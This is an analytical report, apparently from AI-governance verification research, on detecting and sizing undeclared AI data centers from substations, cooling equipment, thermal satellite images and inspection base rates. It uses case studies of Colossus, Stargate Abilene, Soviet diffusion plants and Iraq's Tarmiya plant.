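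Electricity did help the analysts judge whether they had missed a second Chinese diffusion plant. Hughes could not rule one out from photographs, but noted that the 100 MW it would need was hard to reconcile with what they knew of the Chinese grid. This was correct evidence against a second diffusion plant, but it could not exclude a plant using another method. A later estimate in Foreign Relations of the United States wrongly suggested that China had finished enriching the uranium electromagnetically.

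The grid connection of China's second diffusion plant, at Jinkouhe, was visible early in construction. An American satellite image from 1968 shows a finished substation while the two main halls were still at the foundation stage. The next images were taken six years later.

### What carries over to data centers

Reeves's work shows that an analyst can estimate a site's power supply quite accurately even when the government censors information about its grid, but it is much weaker evidence that the same methods would find an unknown site. When a U-2 photographed an atomic complex near Tomsk in 1957, for instance, the CIA already had a good idea where to look. Lowenhaupt explains in *Mission to Birch Woods* that a German tailor had seen thousands of prisoners go to work there, and that a fur hat from the area had traces of enriched uranium on it, which a data center would not leave.

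Reeves also had a fairly simple grid to study. It ran mainly north to south, with long overhead lines through forest and a limited number of large power stations. In a dense modern grid, power can reach a site by many routes and is harder to trace to particular generators. Burying the last stretch of line, as Iraq later did at its Tarmiya enrichment plant, would also remove the clearing through the forest.

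Subtraction would be harder still. The three Urals sites together used about 1,250 MW, equal to 2.3 percent of the capacity of all Soviet power stations in 1958. On a grid with 1,000 GW of capacity, a data center of that size would use about 0.1 percent of it. Outside estimates of ordinary demand are unlikely to be accurate enough to reveal it, although the gap might still be noticeable in a small region.

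Estimating enrichment output from power was less certain than Reeves's results might suggest. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants but were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it. Estimating a data center's output from its power is also uncertain.

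American analysts also missed a change of technology at Verkh-Neyvinsk. The Soviets opened a pilot plant there in 1957 that enriched uranium in centrifuges, which need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, and had a full industrial plant running by 1964. In an estimate that year, the analysts judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large. A data center's owner could similarly increase computing capacity without changing the lines or substation by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

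Finally, a diffusion plant runs at a nearly constant load, so Reeves could treat the power supplied to it as a good guide to its production. A data center's average use is usually well below its capacity, so an equally good estimate of its power supply would leave more doubt about how much computing it was doing.

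## How closely substation capacity matches the demand of known data centers

Analysts can check their estimates for data centers in the United States against many figures published by utilities, builders and tenants, whereas American analysts in 1959 could check their figures for the Soviet plants only against other estimates. At a finished AI campus in Texas, substation capacity is within a few percent of estimated demand. Ten months earlier, inferring the campus's demand from substation capacity would have given a figure wrong by a factor of four. Across the many data centers connected by utilities in Texas and Virginia, demand is often only about half of capacity.

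To estimate a data center's demand, an analyst works out the substation's capacity from its appearance and then assumes that demand is close to that capacity. xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, now called Colossus 1, provides an easy test of the first step. There is much more evidence on how capacity compares with demand.

### Three substations in Memphis

Colossus 1 gets its grid power through three substations. The Federation of American Scientists estimated the capacity of one at about 150 MW because it resembled a neighboring substation that the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had labeled in July 2024.

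The utility's own figures agree with this. According to an update from MLGW (2025), xAI had asked for power in two steps of 150 MW. MLGW was delivering the first 150 MW through two substations, with 8 MW coming through an older one next door and 142 MW through the new one it had labeled. Another new substation, then under construction, would provide the remaining 150 MW.

This is weak support for the method. The reference substation was at the same site, for the same customer and a request of the same size, so the two substations probably had similar designs. The answer was also already public, because MLGW's update came five months before the October 2025 image that the Federation used. And MLGW's figures are for the power it agreed to deliver, not the capacity of the transformers. If each new substation can lose a transformer and still supply its full load, an analyst who counted the transformers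 and judged their ratings correctly would have estimated more than 150 MW.

A utility's substation in an industrial park can serve several customers, so its capacity is a poor guide to how much power any one of them uses. MLGW planned in 2024 to raise the older substation's capacity to 50 MW for $760,000, according to the television station WREG, but by May 2025 xAI was drawing only 8 MW from it.

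The timing of grid connections caused larger errors than the size of substations. In February 2025 the site had about 200,000 chips and 278 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Copies of xAI's electricity bills, described in Hardiman's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026), suggest that the site did not fully connect to its first new substation until April. An analyst who counted only working grid equipment that February would have greatly underestimated the site's demand, because gas turbines supplied most of its power.

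By September, the error would have been in the opposite direction. The third substation looked complete on September 17, 2025, but no cables appeared to connect it to the building, and work in its yard continued in October. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power producer that supplies MLGW, authorized up to 150 MW of additional firm power only in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. Epoch AI assumes that the substation was powering the site by November 2025, as the utility had forecast. That date may be a few months too early, unless xAI first used power that TVA could interrupt.

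With all three substations connected, Colossus 1 has 300 MW of grid power and an estimated 340 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole site needs 408 to 476 MW, so estimating IT power from the grid supply alone would give a figure 26 to 37 percent too low. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts 198 MW of turbines on the site, enough to meet the rest of the demand. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity, puts that capacity at more than 300 MW.

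The bills also give a rough estimate of actual use. xAI spent an average of $4.5 million a month on grid electricity in 2025. At an assumed price of 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, this implies an average draw of about 90 to 125 MW, or roughly 60 to 80 percent of the 150 MW that MLGW had agreed to supply. The average includes the months before April, so the share was probably higher afterward. xAI has also agreed to cut its use when demand on the grid is high, which would lower the average a little.

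Grid capacity did not indicate power demand at Colossus 2, elsewhere in Memphis. The site had no utility power as of mid-2026, according to Cleanview, yet Epoch AI put its IT power at about 946 MW in early November. A very large substation belonging to TVA and MLGW stands just west of the site, so an analyst could easily have assumed that the data center was drawing power from it.

On November 29 Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was getting almost 1 GW more from a 500 kV connection to TVA, according to Voltgrid News in *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). TVA has not given the connection's capacity, line or date. Even if Musk's figure is right, the connection would cover at most two-thirds of the site's power needs, based on the latest estimate of 1,246 MW for the computers alone.

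### Abilene before and after it filled up

Mortenson built two substations at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene and has published their capacities, 200 MW and 1 GW. These figures allow a clean comparison of capacity with demand over time, though they can't show whether an analyst would have judged the capacities correctly from an image. The table compares the two substations with Epoch AI's dated record of the campus, using Epoch's preferred figure of 147 MW of facility power per building.

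| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | Facility power | Substation capacity finished or nearly finished | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 147 MW | 200 MW | 74% |
| January 15, 2026 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW | 1,200 MW | 25% |
| March 24, 2026 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW | 1,200 MW | 25% |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 588 MW | 1,200 MW | 49% |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 882 MW | 1,200 MW | 74% |
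| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,200 MW | 98% |

Using the substations' capacity to estimate demand would have overestimated it by a factor of four in January 2026, but by only 2 percent in November. Mortenson had energized the whole 1 GW substation by March 10, so demand took less than eight months to nearly reach capacity. The smaller substation was ready much further in advance. Mortenson began work on it in May 2022, two years before crews started clearing land for the first two buildings.

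The two buildings need 294 MW, which is more than the 200 MW substation's capacity. Epoch AI judged that the substation was enough for both, perhaps because their IT power is only 206 MW. Timing explains most of the gap. Building 1 needed only 147 MW on its own, and Mortenson had energized the first transformer of the larger substation by December 19, 2025, before Building 2 was fully operational on December 24, by Epoch AI's estimate. If that transformer was typical of the substation, it could add 200 to 250 MW.

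The published 200 MW could also describe the older substation before Mortenson added its third bay. If each bay provided 100 MW, the total with the third would have been 300 MW. The campus also had its own gas plant, with five turbines in place by late September and 360 MW complete by January, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. The two buildings could draw at most 294 MW, and at the typical 60 to 80 percent of capacity, they would average 176 to 235 MW.

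The close match in November is partly circular, because the substations were among the evidence that Epoch AI used. The figures for Abilene's facility power from its six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. The eight buildings would therefore need 1,112 to 1,520 MW, or from 7 percent below the substations' capacity to 27 percent above it.

Company statements about the computers allow a more independent check. Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Crusoe, the developer, had earlier reported the same IT power per building. Eight such buildings have 824 MW of IT power and would need 989 to 1,154 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. The substations would then have 4 to 21 percent more capacity than the campus needs, which is still a good match. But all these figures describe what the campus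 could draw, and no meter readings from Abilene appear to be public.

### What the meters show

Grid operators and utilities can compare the power customers request with the power they use. In April 2025, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel told ERCOT's board in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* that data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 were drawing 49.8 percent of the load they had requested. New large loads of all kinds had started about 220 days late on average.

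A Texas project can enter the forecast without a signed connection agreement if a utility officer vouches for it in a letter. By February 2025, only 55.4 percent of the load promised for 2024 in such letters was in service. For an analyst reading a plan, a signed contract is therefore better evidence than a utility's forecast.

Utilities may build less capacity than customers request. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives a figure closer to what is built, since it covers customers already approved to draw power. They had approval for 9,042 MW, but their individual peaks in one month added up to only 3,883 MW. Their highest combined demand at any one moment was almost the same, 3,801 MW, so the capacity went unused because individual sites drew less than their approved amounts, rather than because they peaked at different times.

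The share is higher when measured by each site's all-time peak instead of its peak in one month. ERCOT (2026) put the all-time peaks at 5.9 GW in April 2026, with another 3.2 GW approved but not yet operating. Both sets of figures include cryptocurrency mines, which often shut down when power is expensive, so the figures are an imperfect guide to AI data centers.

Virginia offers the most useful comparison because of how Dominion writes its contracts. According to Blackwell (2026), the director of Dominion's data center practice, a customer first pays for an engineering study, which does not oblige it to go ahead. The customer then signs a construction agreement and must repay Dominion's costs if it cancels. Once the equipment is complete, but before any power flows, the customer signs an electric service agreement for the installed capacity. The total capacity under service agreements is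 therefore close to the capacity Dominion has built for data centers.

In 2024 that total was 8,115 MW, while the data centers' billed demand was 3,584 MW, or 44 percent of that, according to Blackwell's *Data Center Forecasting* (2025). Billed demand normally reflects a customer's peak, so lower use at night and on weekends does not explain the gap. The load is also steady, with average use at about 90 percent of the peak.

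Older figures give a somewhat higher share. Dominion Energy's *2023 15-Year Data Center Plan* (2023) lists 160 connections from 2013 to 2023, including those still expected that year, with a total capacity of 5,367 MW. Demand in 2023 was 3,183 MW, or 59 percent of that capacity, but some of it came from sites already running before 2013. Subtracting the 462 MW that data centers drew in 2013 lowers the share to about 51 percent.

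| Group | Capacity | Peak demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas data centers due in 2022–2024 | As requested | Not stated in MW | 49.8% |
| Texas large loads with approval, peaks in one month | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 43% |
| Texas large loads with approval, all-time peaks | 9,100 MW | 5,900 MW | 65% |
| Virginia service agreements, 2024 | 8,115 MW | 3,584 MW | 44% |
| Virginia service agreements, 2025 | 8,885 MW | 4,149 MW (forecast) | 47% |
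| Virginia connections, 2013–2023 | 5,367 MW | 3,183 MW | 59% |

This is partly because data centers want their electrical equipment in place before they need it. Blackwell estimates that cloud companies take three to five years to reach full load and that colocation companies, which rent space to other firms, take five to seven. Colocation companies also compete for the same tenants, so several may reserve power for business that only one of them will win. Dominion does not expect its total data center demand, including demand from new sites, to exceed the capacity already under service agreements until 2035.

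An undeclared AI data center might reach its substation's full capacity sooner than one that leases space, because a government running its own training site wouldn't have to wait for tenants. Abilene shows how quickly a single large user can grow to use a substation's capacity. But a government that had trouble buying or making chips might leave a large substation half used for years.

Requests that have not reached construction are even weaker evidence. By July 2025 Dominion had signed contracts for 47 GW of data center capacity, but 30 GW was for engineering studies only. Dominion forecast only 16.6 GW of demand by 2046. In Texas the preliminary forecast for 2032 reached 368 GW, which ERCOT (2026) admits few stakeholders found credible. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two ways to correct the forecast, one based on how many past projects had started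 and the other on a new review of individual large loads. The state regulator chose the review in June, so Texas planners will rely less on historical shares like the 49.8 percent.

### Comparing substations with cooling equipment

For many sites, Epoch AI relies more on cooling equipment than on substations. It estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans, and multiplies by the number of units. Where other figures were available, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of them. In the two cases where it knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it estimated 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, and the water flow in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

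Those results probably overstate the method's accuracy slightly, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference data, and some of the reference values are estimates. Its error margin of a factor of 1.4 covers only 80 percent of cases. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that an estimate of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

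Misidentifying the equipment can cause worse errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

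Even so, cooling equipment is probably a better guide than substations to how much computing a site can do today. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of substation estimates across many sites, and small measuring errors can greatly change a transformer's estimated rating. Builders also install cooling equipment one building at a time, usually after the roof is on, so it follows the site's growth more closely.

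In January 2026, substation capacity at Abilene overstated the IT power in use by a factor of four. Counting chillers would have overstated it by a factor of 1.9, suggesting about 391 MW when 206 MW was in use. The third building had all of its cooling equipment and the fourth had about 80 percent of its chillers, while the rest had few or none.

Where possible, an analyst should estimate a site's power from both its cooling equipment and its substation, and compare the two. If the cooling equipment implies 200 MW of facility power and the substation could supply 600 MW, the site is probably unfinished. If the cooling equipment implies more than the substation could supply, the analyst should look for another power source or check whether some cooling units are spares.

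### Which causes of mismatch matter most

Staged construction is the most important cause of the gap between substation capacity and demand at large sites. It left Abilene's substations with about four times the capacity its demand required in early 2026, and slow growth in load helps explain why Virginia's data centers use less than half of their capacity. Comparing images taken over time can reduce the error in estimating demand from capacity, since new chillers and new cables between a substation and a building show which parts of a campus are close to operating.

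On-site generation affects fewer sites, but it is the main reason a substation estimate can be too low. Such an estimate misses about a third of the demand at Colossus 1 and nearly all of it at Colossus 2. An analyst who overlooked on-site generation could dismiss a very large data center as a small one. For someone looking for undeclared sites, that is a more serious mistake than overestimating a half-empty campus.

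Redundancy affects almost every large substation, but the error is smaller and easier to correct. Using firm capacity removes most of it.

Shared substations are the least important source of error for sites of several hundred megawatts, which normally have their own substations, but they might be the most important for smaller sites. An analyst looking at the older substation beside Colossus 1 could have expected the data center to draw 50 MW when it was drawing 8 MW, and tracing the outgoing cables would not have shown how much power each one carried.

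Substation capacity is best treated as an upper limit on the power a site can draw from the grid. It predicts fairly well how much a single-user AI campus will eventually need, but it is a poor measure of how much any site is using now. The upper limit can also rise without much visible construction, as MLGW's $760,000 upgrade suggests.

The hypothetical substation with a firm capacity of 285 MW could supply about 271,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency. If the site drew only 44 to 47 percent of that capacity, as in Virginia, it would be running about 120,000 to 126,000. An analyst with no evidence about the buildings should therefore report that the site could support about 271,000 but might be running less than half of that today.

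## Telling a working AI data center from other large electricity users

An estimate of how many AI chips a substation could run is only useful if the substation supplies an AI data center. Smelters, steel mills, chip factories, hydrogen plants and bitcoin mines also need large substations, and wind, solar and battery sites use them to send power to the grid. An analyst with a sharp image can rule out most of these quickly, but bitcoin mines are much harder to rule out.

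### Factories, power plants and batteries

Most factories take in raw materials and ship out a product, so they have stockpiles, rail sidings, conveyors, tanks or pipelines. A finished data center needs little besides electricity, network cables and sometimes water. The Federation of American Scientists uses a similar clue for warehouses, treating a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges as probably not a data center.

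Cooling equipment also helps identify a data center, because a data center turns almost all of its electricity into heat. A 300 MW data center needs equipment that can remove about 300 MW of heat. A hydrogen plant that draws the same power needs much less cooling, because it stores roughly two-thirds of that energy in the hydrogen. The table gives typical features of each kind of site, though individual sites vary.

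| Site | What an analyst can see | Why it might look like a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | Parallel halls up to a kilometer or more long, rectifiers that turn the supply into direct current, silos, often a port or railway | Long, low roofs and a steady load |
| Electric steel mill | Scrap piles, a tall furnace building, thick dust-extraction ducts, rail sidings | A large substation for one customer |
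| Chip factory | Exhaust stacks on the roof, tall columns of a gas plant, chemical tanks, parking for thousands of workers | Cooling towers, backup generators and a substation |
| Hydrogen plant | Rectifiers, compressors, gas tanks or a pipeline, wide gaps between units for safety | Rows of cooling fans |
| Wind or solar farm | Turbines or panels over a wide area, no large building | A similar substation |
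| Battery site | Rows of containers, no large building | Containers that resemble generators or small data halls |
| Bitcoin mine | Long sheds or containers with many fans, usually few or no backup generators | Computers, fans and a large substation |

Chip factories are the industrial sites most similar to AI data centers. Mistaking one for a data center would probably do little harm, because there are few large chip factories and inspectors may want to visit them anyway. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories.

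Meter readings would not be enough to identify a data center either. Sharp swings in demand, like those of an arc furnace melting scrap, rule out a data center. But Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the sites with large, continuous loads. A steady 10 MW load could also come from a big hospital or university campus.

### Recognizing a data center

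Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Each is common on its own. Hospitals have generators, office towers have chillers, and a substation may belong to a neighbor. Very few warehouses or factories have all three on the scale of a large data center.

The Federation of American Scientists explains how to tell cooling and power equipment apart in overhead images. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters with large circular fans on top. Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped, with grids of smaller fans that may be distinct only in images with a resolution finer than 30 cm. Backup generators are narrow rectangles in evenly spaced rows along the building, with no fans visible from above. Gas turbines are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

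The size of the cooling equipment relative to the building can be as informative as its presence. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a large cooling-tower array beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only ordinary air-cooled chillers and could be mistaken for a hotel or supermarket.

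Any of Epoch AI's three features can be missing or hard to see, as with the fans at Amazon's standard buildings and the roofed substations in China. Backup generators are also becoming a less reliable clue because, according to Epoch AI, their capacity is sometimes far below a site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

The combination of all three features also does not separate AI data centers from those that run websites or store files. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report a range of 335 to 1,325 from the same research and note that it is probably an undercount. Many of these sites would have all three.

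A high power density suggests that a data center is used for AI. The 2,000-square-meter building in Koopmanschap and Barten's example would use about 5 kW per square meter. But the Ajman data center, which its developer advertised as designed for AI, has a planned capacity of 100 MW on 100,000 square meters, or only 1 kW per square meter. A low density is poor evidence against a site being used for AI.

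Software can sort data centers by their likely use, but it needs good records. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a model on public information about each site's infrastructure. Some sites had direct evidence of AI use, and the rest were left unlabeled because they might also be AI sites. The study uses the model to screen for a list with a higher share of AI sites, not to establish the use of each one. A government hiding a data center would be unlikely to publish the information such a model needs.

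A company's standard building designs can also help identify a data center. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used these designs and the arrangement of buildings on a campus to confirm sites listed in commercial records. Even with addresses, the study had to allow for old images and for locations that pointed to the wrong building on a campus. An undeclared government site might not follow any known design, although a state that had built declared data centers could well reuse their plans.

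### Bitcoin mines

A bitcoin mine is a building or group of containers full of specialized computers that compete to earn bitcoin. Like an AI data center, it turns nearly all its electricity into heat, needs many fans and can run around the clock. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, American energy officials have identified 137 mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest use up to 500 MW.

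Backup power is usually the best visible difference between an AI data center and a cryptocurrency mine. A mine that loses its supply stops earning money but loses no work, so its owner has little reason to buy hundreds of diesel generators. Mining computers are also cheap compared with AI chips and tolerate hotter air, so many mines use plain sheds with fans along the walls, where an AI data center would have chillers and a pipe network for liquid cooling.

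These differences come from business decisions and could disappear at a government site. An operator that only trains models can tolerate an occasional outage, so it might leave out most of the backup generators. Mines that cool their computers with liquid have outdoor cooling units much like those of an AI site. Some mining companies have converted sites to AI, keeping the grid connection and replacing or rebuilding the halls. An analyst who dismissed a site as a mine two years ago should therefore look at it again, especially if new chillers or generators have appeared.

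Watching a site over time may help tell an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine. If most of the fans stop whenever power is expensive, the site is more likely to be a mine. This is only moderate evidence, since some AI operators, such as xAI in Memphis, also agree to cut their power use when the grid is under strain.

### How well image recognition works

*Data Center Classifier* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, tested whether software could recognize data centers in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software detected every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

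That pattern fits the change in cooling equipment at around 10 MW, but the perfect score is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites. With 10 sites, a true detection rate as low as 74 percent would still produce a perfect score one time in twenty. With 30 sites, the rate would have to be 90 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

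They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. A program that flagged every large industrial building would detect every data center. For someone searching a whole country, the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate. A fair test would include plenty of bitcoin mines and chip factories. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" because data centers are hard to separate systematically from other industrial sites.

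In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite images do little to track the spread of computing capacity, even when the sites are known. The number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to work out from above. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see chips through a roof, but says they can still independently confirm what a developer has built and support broad estimates of capacity.

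In April 2025, the developer at Ajman announced that the steel structures were complete, but workers were still laying foundations that month. The steelwork still looked incomplete in August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 when xAI had sought permits for only 15.

Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip, which an analyst usually has to infer from who owns the site and when it opened. Their doubt about power is less justified now that Epoch AI can often estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, though the site may use less power than its capacity. An analyst with good reason to think that a large, undeclared data center is there can decide to request an inspection without knowing the number of chips.

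### Finding out which equipment is running

Ordinary satellite images can sometimes show whether a data center is operating. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan can leave colored fringes in the image. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the entrances and fringes on many fans as strong evidence that two buildings are operating, and puts the site's IT power at 133 MW. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* reports fringes on only a few fans of one building, with construction equipment still nearby. It counts that site as 0 MW, since a few moving fans may only mean that engineers are testing them.

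Thermal images could add more detail, because they record the heat that equipment gives off. A transformer's core produces some heat whenever the transformer is energized, and its windings produce more as the current rises. Suppose a 100 MVA transformer gives off 60 kW with no load and another 300 kW at full load. The heat from the windings depends on the square of the current, so at half load the total would be

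60 + 300 × 0.5² = 135 kW

or 38 percent of the 360 kW at full load. An analyst could probably distinguish a cold transformer from a heavily loaded one. Estimating megawatts would be much harder, since wind, sunshine and cooling fans also change the surface temperature.

The best-known thermal image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu, a British company that sells satellite images, captured it at a resolution of 3.5 meters, so a 10-meter transformer is about three pixels long. SatVu (2025) describes distinct heat patterns from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and claims that they clearly show which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

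If this is right, an analyst could use thermal images to correct several of the errors in a substation estimate. An unconnected spare transformer would be cold, and so would the transformers for a part of the campus that had not opened. Warm chillers beside a cold substation would suggest that the site was running on its own turbines.

SatVu published no temperatures or electricity readings with the image, so outsiders cannot check how well the heat patterns match the site's electricity use. The company also has a commercial interest in the claim. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes SatVu's hope of selling such images to investors who want to know when a data center starts up. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that a data center's startup is often visible days or weeks before a company announces it.

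SatVu also presented the image as showing activity in near real time, but the image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it in December 2025. It came from HotSat-1, a satellite that worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024).

There seems to be no published independent test of whether SatVu's images can reveal the load on a data center's transformers or chillers. Researchers should be able to run one by comparing HotSat-1 images, which the European Space Agency (ESA) has offered them access to, with electricity records from a willing operator. Newer images are also available from HotSat-2, which launched in March 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported its commercial start in June. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal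 images from drones to work out when a data center began operating, but a drone needs access to the airspace.

Thermal images would probably be more useful for ruling out heavy industry than for ruling out bitcoin mines. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu also wants to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns, which have a few very hot spots. Data centers and bitcoin mines both have many moderately warm cooling units. The Rockdale image may show that computers were running, but the heat alone would not show whether they were mining bitcoin or training an AI model.

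### False alarms and inspections

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 new large substations, not counting those at declared data centers, and 5 of them serve undeclared data centers. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of the undeclared data centers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other sites. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured the rates for this kind of search.

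The test would flag 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 undeclared data centers on average, and 995 × 0.05 = 49.75 other sites. The share of flagged sites that are real would be

4.5 / (4.5 + 49.75) = 8.3%

A second test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 2.5, if its errors are independent of the first test's. About 62 percent of the sites that both tests flag would then be correctly identified.

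| Sites still flagged | Undeclared data centers | Other sites | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After one test | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8.3% |
| After two tests | 4.05 | 2.49 | 62% |
| After three tests | 3.65 | 0.12 | 97% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that a site is a real AI data center by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Reducing false alarms helps more here than raising the detection rate. If the first test wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other sites, 31 percent of the sites it flagged would be real, up from 8.3 percent. Raising its detection rate to 100 percent instead would increase that share to only 9.1 percent.

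Independence is a strong assumption, because if the first test looks for outside fans and the second looks for heat from them, a bitcoin mine will pass both. Suppose 25 of the 49.75 false alarms from the first test are mines, and the second test flags all of them. About 26 false alarms would remain, and only 13 percent of the flagged sites would be working AI data centers.

A better second test would use a different kind of evidence, such as chip sales, construction contracts or a whistleblower's account. Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. These records rarely give a building's location, but they could show whether a site's operator had bought AI chips or mining computers.

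With these numbers, requesting an inspection after a single test would usually be a mistake, because inspectors would have to visit about 54 sites to find four or five data centers. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Covering the list under a similar quota would take three years, and the inspected state could reasonably complain that most of the visits had been to factories and bitcoin mines.

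Two independent tests would cut the list to six or seven sites, and inspecting all of them would be reasonable. Nearly four in ten of those visits would still find nothing improper, so the state should be asked to explain the site, not accused of cheating. A smelter's owner could settle the matter by showing inspectors the production halls. A bitcoin mine might take longer, because inspectors would have to check what kind of computers were in the racks.

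Even in a state with no undeclared data centers, two tests would flag an average of 2.5 of the 1,000 substations, so a list of two or three suspicious sites is not in itself evidence of cheating. A short list also does not guarantee that the search was complete. If the state had five undeclared data centers, two tests would miss about one, and the analyst would not know which of the unflagged substations served it. Repeating the search as new images and records arrive would give the analyst another chance to find it without burdening the state under suspicion.

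## Hiding or avoiding dedicated grid works

A government that expected analysts to search for substations and power lines could try to hide or avoid them by burying the line, reusing an old factory's connection, generating electricity on site, or building beside a power plant or on military land. How well these methods work would depend mainly on how much power the data center needs. The closest published precedent is an Iraqi uranium plant that needed about as much power as a fairly large data center.

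### Iraq's underground supply at Tarmiya

In the late 1980s Iraq built a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Its machines, called calutrons, used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium ions, so the lighter isotope followed a tighter curve than the heavier one. The method needs a lot of electricity. Intelligence agencies had always assumed they would detect such a project early, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

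Analysts misjudged the Tarmiya plant in Iraq, which received its power through an underground 30 kV line from a substation several kilometers away. The Federation of American Scientists gives the substation's capacity as 150 MW and describes the plant as having no security fence and "no visible electrical capacity".

That description is probably too strong. Davis and Kay, who had both inspected Iraqi sites in 1991, describe the same underground line in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, but they also mention a 175 MW substation on the site. Buried cables ran from this substation to two buildings beside the main hall, which held 132 transformers of 1 MW each behind long rows of doors. A smaller enrichment building had 25 more transformers, of 1 to 2 MW each. The total comes to between 157 and 182 MW, which is consistent with the 175 MW figure. An analyst looking from above could have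 seen plenty of equipment, but would have seen no overhead line leading to the plant and might not have recognized the transformer buildings.

Before the Gulf War in early 1991, the only Iraqi nuclear facilities outsiders knew of were at the Tuwaitha research center, and Iraq left Tarmiya out of its first declaration to inspectors that April, according to FAS. During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Davis and Kay explain that this reaction confirmed the site's importance. The Pentagon mistook Al Furat, where Iraq was working on centrifuges, for a general industrial facility and did not attack it, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

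Tarmiya is therefore good evidence that a plant using about 150 MW can stand in the open without outsiders understanding what it is, but weaker evidence that the buried line was the reason. Davis and Kay blame the fact that hardly anyone, in intelligence agencies or among independent experts, believed a country would still choose this way of enriching uranium. Analysts who think a technology is obsolete have no reason to look for its power supply, whereas people checking an AI agreement would be looking for data centers from the start.

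Once inspectors reached the site, its power supply helped reveal its purpose. Iraq said the main hall was a transformer factory, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rejected this because the hall had no equipment for shaping metal or winding coils. The hall did have a power supply of more than 100 MW and a large flow of purified cooling water, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). At Tuwaitha, the inspectors were also suspicious of a 7.4 MW supply to a building whose declared use needed far less. An electrical engineer who defected that May told them about the calutron project.

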